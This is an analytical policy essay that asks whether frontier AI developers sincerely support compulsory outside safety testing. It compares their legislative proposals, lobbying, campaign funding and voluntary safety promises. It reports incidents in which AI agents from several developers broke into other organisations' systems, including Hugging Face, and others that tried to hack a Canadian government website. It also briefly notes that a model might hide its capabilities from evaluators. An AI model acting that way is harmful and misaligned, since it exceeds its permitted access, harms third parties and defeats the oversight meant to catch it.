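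OpenAI presents Altman and Brockman's essay of the same day as a starting point for shared safety standards. Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Their plan is bolder than Amodei's in one way, because it concerns how capable AI should become as well as how quickly. But the essay doesn't say who would enforce the plan, so it leaves most of the seven questions unanswered. OpenAI may still intend the June blueprint to answer them, but if so, nobody could stop a company that crossed a threshold too early.

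### What the companies mean by safety

Both companies ask for testing against a short list of catastrophes. OpenAI lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and recursive self-improvement. Anthropic lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Neither list includes fraud, discrimination, invasions of privacy or lost jobs.

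Khan calls this narrowing the most consequential choice in OpenAI's document. She writes that it is defensible because the catastrophic risks are there, and convenient because it shifts the burden from the developers to the government. She also notes that most AI regulation is a response to the harms it leaves out. Those harms arise every day in the companies' ordinary business. Even if a model had passed every test for biological weapons, a rule against hiring discrimination could still apply to thousands of customers using it.

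Anthropic replies that it chose dangers that could be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Testing before release is also better suited to harms that can't be remedied afterwards, such as an epidemic, than to those that can. If a model turns out to favour men when it ranks job applications, regulators can discover this from its decisions, order the developer to fix it and compensate the people it harmed. A narrow agency may be easier to run too, since an evaluator who is good at finding software flaws would have no special ability to predict unemployment. But Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure two of OpenAI's four areas, loss of control and self-improvement.

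This reply is convincing only if other laws are free to deal with the other harms. A federal law that defined safety narrowly but preempted state law broadly would not cover everyday harms and would also stop the states from addressing them. Anthropic said in June that federal law should not displace state law outside the functions it takes over. OpenAI wants to preempt only state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", and lists child protection, energy and education among the subjects it would leave to the states. It doesn't list discrimination or fraud, though it also doesn't say that states would lose authority over them.

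The boundary could be hard to find in practice. Suppose a state requires developers to stop their models from writing emails that trick people into giving up their bank passwords. The state would call this a fraud law, but a developer that wanted to avoid it could call it a law about cyberattacks, which only Congress may regulate. Khan expects years of litigation over such cases unless Congress defines the phrase precisely.

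### The complaint that the terms are too weak

Some critics think that even Amodei's November terms would let the companies continue work they should not be doing at all. The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September would ban superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying that blog posts are nice but laws are better. Sanders compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, where a driver should brake rather than just ease off the accelerator.

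Amodei says he believes that developers can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Someone who agreed with him could sincerely want strict testing while opposing a ban. Someone who expects superintelligence to escape any control would find his plan absurd, even if he was sincere. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or how he would find out that it wasn't. He also asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The answer would distinguish Amodei's worry about China from his wish to keep building.

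Other critics accept the idea of slowing down but disagree with the proposed waiting periods. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, considers them too short and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The arithmetic above partly supports him. Waits of 90 and 60 days would allow at most four to six generations a year, and progress could still be very fast if each was a large improvement.

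Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise a more basic objection, according to Common Dreams. They argue that regulators can't safely approve models one at a time, because scientists don't know how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose. Under such a system, they say, companies could carry on with dangerous work "but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, the power to block models is less useful than it seems, because the evaluator won't reliably know which ones to block.

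This objection applies less to a wait between generations, since the wait is required whether or not anyone has found a problem. It applies somewhat to capability thresholds, because a model may hide what it can do, and probably most to risk reports. Mowshowitz doubts that any rule requiring such reports could stop a reluctant company from gaming it, and notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California's law alongside its own safety policy. An evaluator who reads only the compliance document may learn little about how the company makes decisions.

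## What companies did when particular laws were at stake

Companies choose the terms of their own proposals, but when a legislator writes a bill, they have to respond to someone else's terms, which sometimes have a real chance of becoming law. This has happened often enough since 2022 to compare what companies ask for in general with what they did about particular bills.

### Europe and California, 2022–2024

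When the EU was drafting its AI Act, some legislators wanted to treat general-purpose models as "high-risk" in themselves, a category that carries heavy duties and includes systems that screen job applicants. Documents that Time magazine published in June 2023 show that OpenAI argued against this in a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, shortly before it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI said that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high-risk by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 left out the wording OpenAI disliked and gave general-purpose models a separate, lighter set of duties.

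OpenAI's argument was reasonable, since the same model can both write birthday cards and rank job applicants. But in May 2023, about a week after asking the US Senate to require licences, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days. OpenAI was trying to soften the Act's rules for its existing systems at the same time as Altman was asking for strict rules on future ones.

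*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the requirement for outside evaluation is in a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, not in the Act itself. Companies that sign the code must use outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already considered safe or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers evaluation, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI therefore accepted some outside evaluation in Europe, subject to the code's exceptions, only months after telling Washington that testing should be voluntary.

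California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was a much harder test of companies' sincerity. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year to check that they were following the rules. An early version would have let the state seek penalties before anyone was hurt.

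In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company wanted the state to penalise developers only after a catastrophe or when one was imminent, and to let the quality of a developer's safety plan affect its liability. It also wanted to remove plans for a new state agency from the bill. Wiener made several of these changes in August. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this.

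The amendments limited when the state could seek a fine. Under the early version, it could have sought one if an auditor found that a developer had skipped the tests in its own safety plan, even if the model had not harmed anyone. Under the amended version, the state could still have asked a court for an order, but it generally could not have fined the company without harm or an imminent threat. Two years later, Anthropic took nearly the opposite position, proposing in its June framework that a missing evaluation should itself be a violation.

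OpenAI opposed SB 1047 outright. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised any provision of the bill, and that Congress had not acted. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered his company, xAI. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

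OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which would have been compulsory, on the grounds that the rules should be federal. A few months later, when the new Trump administration asked for advice on AI policy, OpenAI could have requested a federal version. Instead it asked for voluntary testing, with protection from state laws in return. Transformer quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts under the name Roon, defending the submission as written for its audience, because the company had to find out what the White House would accept. If that is true, OpenAI still declined to ask for compulsory federal rules when it thought they would be unwelcome.

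### State laws with and without an audit

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became California law in September 2025. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for outside audits in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed. Developers instead only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

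Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, a few days after legislators had removed the audit requirement. Endorsing the bill before the legislature's final vote carried some risk, because much of the industry disliked it, but the endorsement doesn't show whether Anthropic would have accepted the audit. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so under OpenAI's proposal a developer could have met a compulsory state law by joining a federal programme that it was free to leave.

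Much the same happened with New York's RAISE Act. CSIS reports that the first version required third-party evaluation, which met "fierce opposition", and that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version without it in December 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic had complained in June that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support when Hochul signed it, while also calling for a federal law. They gave up very little by supporting it then, because the bill had already passed and no longer contained the clause their industry had fought hardest.

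Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature had passed by early June 2026, kept the requirement that large developers have an independent audit every year. At that point it was the only one of the three state laws to require an outside audit, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a guide to a federal proposal by the law firm DLA Piper.

Neither company's general statements make clear where it stood on the Illinois bill. In July Anthropic (2026) said it had supported newly passed transparency laws in several states, but didn't name them. OpenAI published its blueprint in the same week that DLA Piper said it expected the governor to sign the bill soon. Like the Illinois bill, OpenAI's proposal included an annual outside audit, so the company was asking to copy the audit into federal law, which is better than trying to abolish it. But a developer about to face an annual audit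 in Illinois would lose little by accepting one nationally, especially if it got protection from other state laws in exchange.

Two other California bills dealt with auditors. SB 813, from Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and an early version gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have set up a state register of AI auditors and required them to be independent. Neither bill had become law when the 2025 session ended.

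A frontier developer could have supported AB 1405 without taking on many new duties, because the bill put most of them on auditors. It also addressed the shortage of trustworthy evaluators that Anthropic now describes as an obstacle. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI campaigned prominently for it. This is weak evidence against their sincerity, because a company can't campaign for every bill it supports. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

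### The bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would have required audits by licensed outside bodies every six months, and CAISI's director could have asked for more. Auditors who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have had to refer it to prosecutors.

Much of the opposition came from people who wanted stronger rules. The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, and 203 state lawmakers objected to its three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes their warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court. OpenAI had published a blueprint a day before the draft, and Anthropic published its framework six days after, so each offered Congress an alternative while the draft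 was open for comment.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers by their finances over the previous three years:

| | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | An annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
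| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The audit, and an assessment by a licensed verifier of whether its safeguards are adequate |

A developer must meet both financial conditions to be covered, so a new company that spent billions but had no revenue would be exempt from both kinds of check. Anthropic's June framework would cover it. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which helps small companies but would make it hard to deal with a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous.

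The bill also gives verifiers a reason to report problems, which partly offsets the temptation to please the companies that hire them. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it has approved proves inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored.

The standard for passing is generous, because risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring $200 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass easily, because the expected damage is $10 billion. Most people would probably be alarmed by a 1% chance of a catastrophe on that scale. A developer that sincerely feared catastrophe should want Congress to change the definition of acceptable mitigation.

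The companies' reaction to the FRONTIER Act is harder to establish than their reaction to SB 1047. In October Anthropic circulated its own draft, which LawAI's Charlie Bullock considered weaker than the Act. Section 9(b) of the Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and Anthropic's draft would override state rules in the same areas.

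In September OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before adjourning. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which gave it an obvious reason for urgency. But Republicans still controlled both houses, and the main House bill would have limited what states could require. OpenAI may have wanted safety rules quickly, or it may have wanted Congress to preempt state laws while that was still possible. A request for the rules without preemption would have shown that it wanted the rules for their own sake, but its June blueprint had asked for both.

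### Who wanted to stop the states

Companies and officials had been fighting over federal preemption of state AI laws for more than a year. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on such laws. Amodei publicly opposed it in June, although it would have freed Anthropic from following different rules in different states. OpenAI and Google had both asked for preemption in March. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on July 1. Amodei opposed the measure while it still had a real chance of passing, which is some of the better evidence in Anthropic's favour.

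After Congress refused to block state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge these laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. The White House also opposed a Republican bill in Utah that would have required large developers to publish safety plans, and the bill died in the state senate. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

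Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, which changed what the companies could hope to get. On November 19, Trahan announced that her bill would now set a minimum standard and leave stronger state laws in place. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

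Amodei's call for a federal floor came eleven days after Trahan's announcement, which supports the suspicion that he was following the new majority. But Anthropic had taken roughly the same position in June, when Republicans controlled Congress and a floor had little chance of passing. Its October draft does suggest it will give up state protections to get a bill.

### The White House accord

On September 29 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump, promising internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) adds that they agreed to make sure their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and each company can choose its own auditor.

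A company that wanted only to look supervised could have stopped after the White House ceremony. It had promised independent auditing and faced no penalty for breaking that promise. It could also have told Congress that a law was no longer necessary.

Anthropic kept asking for legislation after the accord. Its draft bill was circulating in Congress by mid-October, and Amodei asked for stronger legislation in November. OpenAI's executives also kept calling for federal rules, Reuters reports, although Altman and Brockman's November essay left the government's role vague. This is modest evidence that both companies wanted more than the appearance of oversight. They may also have expected voters to dismiss a voluntary promise, or wanted a law that would bind their rivals.

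The accord is more useful for judging the other signatories. Signing it doesn't show that Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI want a compulsory law, because Trump presents self-regulation as an alternative to restrictions and these companies have not matched Anthropic's or OpenAI's proposals for such a law.

### What the companies spent on lobbying

Federal lobbying reports show how much companies spend and which subjects they raise. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million.

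Both AI companies then set quarterly records for lobbying spending. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.11 million from July to September and OpenAI $1.53 million. That brings their nine-month totals to about $5.6 million and $3.8 million. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, more than either company's nine-month total, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

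These sums are tiny for such companies. Over the same nine months, Anthropic spent about 0.02% of its revenue on lobbying, which is not much of a sacrifice, whatever it lobbied for.

The subjects companies lobbied on are slightly more informative than the sums they spent. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* says that OpenAI raised cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models, safety oversight, copyright, and antitrust protection for sharing information. Anthropic's list included export controls, children's online safety and the electricity costs of data centres. But Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that listing a subject doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a particular provision. A lobbyist who asked for stronger evaluations could file the same report as one who asked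 for weaker ones.

### Campaign money

The companies' leaders and investors put much larger sums into elections, on opposite sides. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections), wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards. A nonprofit linked to it, Public First Action, campaigns on policy and also supports committees that back candidates.

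| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company's | Public First Action | $40 million |
| Dario Amodei | Personal | Public First super PAC | $1 million |
| Several Anthropic employees | Personal | Public First super PAC | $2.15 million in one quarter |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, an OpenAI investor | Personal and the firm's | Leading the Future | $50 million |

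Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* gives the employees' figure, and Reuters gives the figures for the Brockmans and the investors. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity.

Anthropic's $40 million came in two equal gifts, in February and July, and the company says that neither can be used to influence an election. The gifts could still free up other money for elections. Suppose a group has $50 million from other donors and plans to spend $20 million on public education and $30 million on elections. If Anthropic gives it $20 million for education only, the group can spend all $50 million of its other money on elections without breaking the restriction. There is no evidence that Public First Action did this.

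Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the White House accord for the company and co-wrote its November essay on keeping people in control. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, the group he had funded, was opposing rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Leading the Future, told Reuters that some leaders in the industry "want to pay lip service to regulation".

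More charitably, someone could want one federal testing law and think that fifty state laws would be a mess. Leading the Future says it wants a strong national framework, and in 2025 Brockman wrote that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". But in its best-known campaign, the network spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress in New York. That is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's stated position, because OpenAI had expressed support for the act when the governor signed it.

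Public First spent about $15 million to help Bores, who lost the June primary to Micah Lasher. Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear vote against regulation.

Leading the Future's victory angered people at OpenAI. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million to the group but backed out after pressure from employees. He told staff that the issue had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). He didn't say he had changed his mind about the group's aims, so his withdrawal is better evidence of the employees' views than of his own.

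Public First, which supports AI regulation, says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future, on the other side, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A tracker cited by Stan counts only $79 million from AI super PACs, but it covers only House and Senate races, and Leading the Future also spent money on a race for governor. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong about the midterms when he said in October that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation.

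According to an Intercept investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in Congress with help from Public First, a network that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, helped to fund. Anthropic supported the bill only hesitantly in 2024, but Amodei's funding suggests that the company wanted more than mild regulation.

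### The record as a whole

In the table below, "unclear" means that the company's general statements don't settle its position on that text.

| Law or proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–2023 | Unclear | Sought amendment | Google and Microsoft sought amendment |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Sought amendment, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Google and Meta opposed; Musk supported |
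| Ten-year moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Opposed | Wanted preemption in general | Google wanted preemption in general |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Google signed, xAI signed in part, Meta refused |
| SB 53, 2025 | Supported, without the audit | Sought amendment | Unclear |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Criticised, then supported | Supported on signing | Unclear |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Largely silent | Largely silent | Unclear |
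| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Great American AI Act draft, 2026 | Unclear; offered its own framework | Unclear; offered its own blueprint | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Unclear; offered its own draft | Unclear; asked for a national law | Unclear |
| White House accord, 2026 | Signed, and kept asking for a law | Signed, and kept asking for a law | Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed |

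Anthropic was usually more favourable to regulation than OpenAI, often while the outcome was still uncertain, as when it opposed the moratorium and backed SB 53. But it has not clearly campaigned for a politician's bill that required outside testing. The closest case is SB 1047, where it asked for weaker enforcement and then came close to endorsing the bill but did not.

OpenAI's support has tended to come late or with conditions. It opposed the strongest state bill, sought a way around a milder one and supported another when the governor signed it. The federal testing proposals it made in January 2025, March 2025 and June 2026 all included protection from state laws. This is consistent with OpenAI accepting testing in order to get a single national rulebook, but also with a sincere belief that only the federal government could test models properly.

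The innocent explanation for the changed positions is that the companies changed their minds because the evidence changed. In 2024 nobody had a model that could find thousands of serious software flaws, and a cautious person could reasonably have thought SB 1047 premature. By June 2026, because of Claude Mythos Preview, even some officials in a deregulatory White House had come to believe they needed a way to examine models before release.

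The strategic explanation is that the companies changed their position when they could no longer expect to avoid regulation. Illinois had passed its audit requirement, and House members from both parties were about to publish a draft bill requiring audits twice a year. A company that expects to be audited anyway gains more from helping to write the rules than from opposing them.

The companies would have changed their position in about June 2026 under either explanation, so the timing doesn't favour one over the other. Anthropic's conditional support for compulsory testing in March 2025 favours the innocent explanation, because the US government was then moving away from regulation. OpenAI has no comparable record from that period, and the strategic explanation fits it better.

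A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, offers a cleaner test of sincerity. It would require outside audits, but CSIS says it is far from final approval and expects that legislators may remove or soften the audits, as they did in California. A company that supported audits only because they seemed inevitable would have no reason to defend them there. Trahan's new bill is also a test, because it would add audits but leave states free to demand more. OpenAI would have to decide whether it still wants compulsory testing without getting preemption of state laws in return.

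## What companies did when their own safety promises became costly

A company can usually drop a voluntary promise by editing a web page, without the fine it would risk by breaking a law. Frontier developers have made many safety promises since 2023, mostly before anyone's models came close to posing the dangers those promises covered. Some of the promises later became burdensome to keep, and how each company responded is a good guide to how it might behave under a testing law.

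### Scoring the promises

In July 2023 the White House persuaded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and three other companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including one to have outsiders test new models. Nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the answers. The whole team settled the rest.

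OpenAI met 25 of the 30 criteria and Anthropic 24. The average company met 16, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, met four.

Companies did best on the promises that were easiest to keep. All 16 described what their models can do, which also advertises them. But 11 scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft, and the average score there was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but its company scores can't produce an average that high.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the US government, through agreements that let CAISI's predecessor test their models. They are also the two companies that later asked for compulsory testing. Their early acceptance of voluntary testing is slight evidence that they were sincere, although the agreements also gave them practice and a working relationship with the tester.

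A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound because they don't make any. Meta got the point for protecting children through a partnership with child-safety groups, even though, as Wang and colleagues note, encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse.

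At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which explain what dangers a company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared 12 of these frameworks with 65 criteria that draw on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they think may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint is that the commitments are often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them.

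The most recent scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents and a voluntary company survey. The table sets some of their grades beside the White House scores.

| Company | White House criteria met, end of 2024 | Overall grade, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
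| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google | 77% | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) | D |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the previous edition. The panel also said that reassuring messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It did not name Anthropic in this criticism.

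These grades reward openness as well as safety. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that the four companies that ignored the survey all got a D- or an F. One of them, Mistral, objected that the index doesn't suit developers of open models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that a grade doesn't certify how safely a model behaves in use. The institute also campaigns, and is best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development, so a company that keeps building more powerful models will struggle to earn a high grade from it. The panel considered no evidence after June 3, a week before Anthropic published its framework and before most of the year's incidents and delays.

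### The promise to pause

The panel's most damaging finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

Anthropic's promise was the clearest of the four. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and listed the safeguards each level required. Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy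 research institute GovAI, explains that the pause would have covered deployment too.

The policy did constrain Anthropic. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 safeguards, including filters against help with biological weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. But it met the level's security standard partly by narrowing it about a week before the release, so that the standard no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to systems that handle the model's weights.

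On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of the policy removed the promise to pause, so Anthropic no longer commits to stopping when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

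That argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise despite having several competitors. The main difference by 2026 was that Anthropic was much closer to having to keep the promise. Anthropic also said that it had hoped the industry would reach agreement about risks and that this had not happened, so it may have expected in 2023 that rivals would soon make the same promise.

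Anthropic replaced the fixed trigger with more disclosure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside reviews. These are useful, but they don't oblige the company to stop, and it can change them easily. By July 8 it had revised the new version four times, about once every five weeks, though some of the changes may have been small.

A sincere company that wanted a law to bind everybody could reasonably decide that stopping alone was pointless, and Anthropic asked for such a law less than four months later. It also announced the change instead of quietly ignoring the old promise. A strategic company would have been more likely to drop the promise, but not overwhelmingly so. A likelihood ratio of about 2/3 seems fair, though like the others in this section it is a rough judgement. It would lower a 50% probability of sincerity to 40%.

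The episode is better evidence about the reliability of voluntary promises than about Anthropic's motives. Anthropic went back on its voluntary commitments, and nine months later, in November, Amodei himself argued, according to the Greek site Infocom, that the public is at risk if even one company does so.

OpenAI had loosened its equivalent document, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The new version allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's.

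Those conditions make the clause better than a simple right to copy the least careful competitor. But Anthropic's excuse fits OpenAI less well. A company that would fall too far behind if it alone were careful should want a law that makes its rivals careful too, and a month earlier OpenAI had told the Trump administration that testing should be voluntary. A ratio of about 1/2 is therefore more appropriate. The Future of Life Institute also wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisory group, because a framework binds a company very little if the people it is meant to restrain can set it aside.

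### Computing power and military contracts

OpenAI made a more measurable promise in July 2023. It said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much cleverer than people.

The team, which Sutskever and Leike led, lasted less than a year. When Leike left in May 2024, he said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never given it the promised share. OpenAI closed the team and said it would integrate the work into its wider research.

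The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so if the company's supply then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total. OpenAI could argue that other teams have since used at least that much for safety research, but it hasn't published figures that would let outsiders check. A sincere company might have reorganised the team after its leaders quarrelled, but it would have had good reason to show that the computing power still went to the same purpose. This looks like an ordinary broken promise, with a ratio of about 1/3.

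Customers can also persuade companies to abandon promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually gave up earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. But Anthropic kept its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and lost government business over them in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause. It is hard to explain both decisions by Anthropic's general willingness to keep promises. Perhaps it thought that refusing a contract would achieve something even if its rivals accepted, but that pausing would not if they kept going.

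### Telling people about incidents

In 2026 several developers had to decide how quickly to admit that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main cases.

| Developer | Victims | How the public learned that the developer's AI was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | OpenAI announced it on July 21, about a week after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion |
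| Anthropic | Three organisations, which it did not name | Anthropic announced it on July 30, after reviewing 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | One company | Meta's explanation, in early August, was a mistake in the setup of a test by Irregular, a security start-up |
| Google | Three companies, in May | Google disclosed it on September 18, after questions from the Wall Street Journal |

OpenAI gets little credit for its announcement, because Hugging Face already knew that somebody had broken in and was likely to find out who. Anthropic searched its own records for incidents, but only just after OpenAI's admission, when journalists were bound to ask other companies whether the same thing had happened to them. A company acting strategically might also have disclosed its incidents before being asked. But Google was in the same position and said nothing for another seven weeks. At least 110 days passed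 between its model's attacks and its disclosure, though Google may not have discovered the attacks immediately.

The comparison with Google suggests that a company could have kept quiet, at least for a while, so Anthropic's announcement is modest evidence of sincerity, perhaps 1.5. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders had reviewed the 141,000 runs, because Anthropic alone decided what counted as a break-in.

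Outsiders can find some incidents without a company's help. On September 28 the AI evaluator Transluce said that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It noticed similarities to earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. A developer could often settle such a question quickly by checking its own records, which is a reason for a law to require prompt reporting, however candid companies are.

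### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved model

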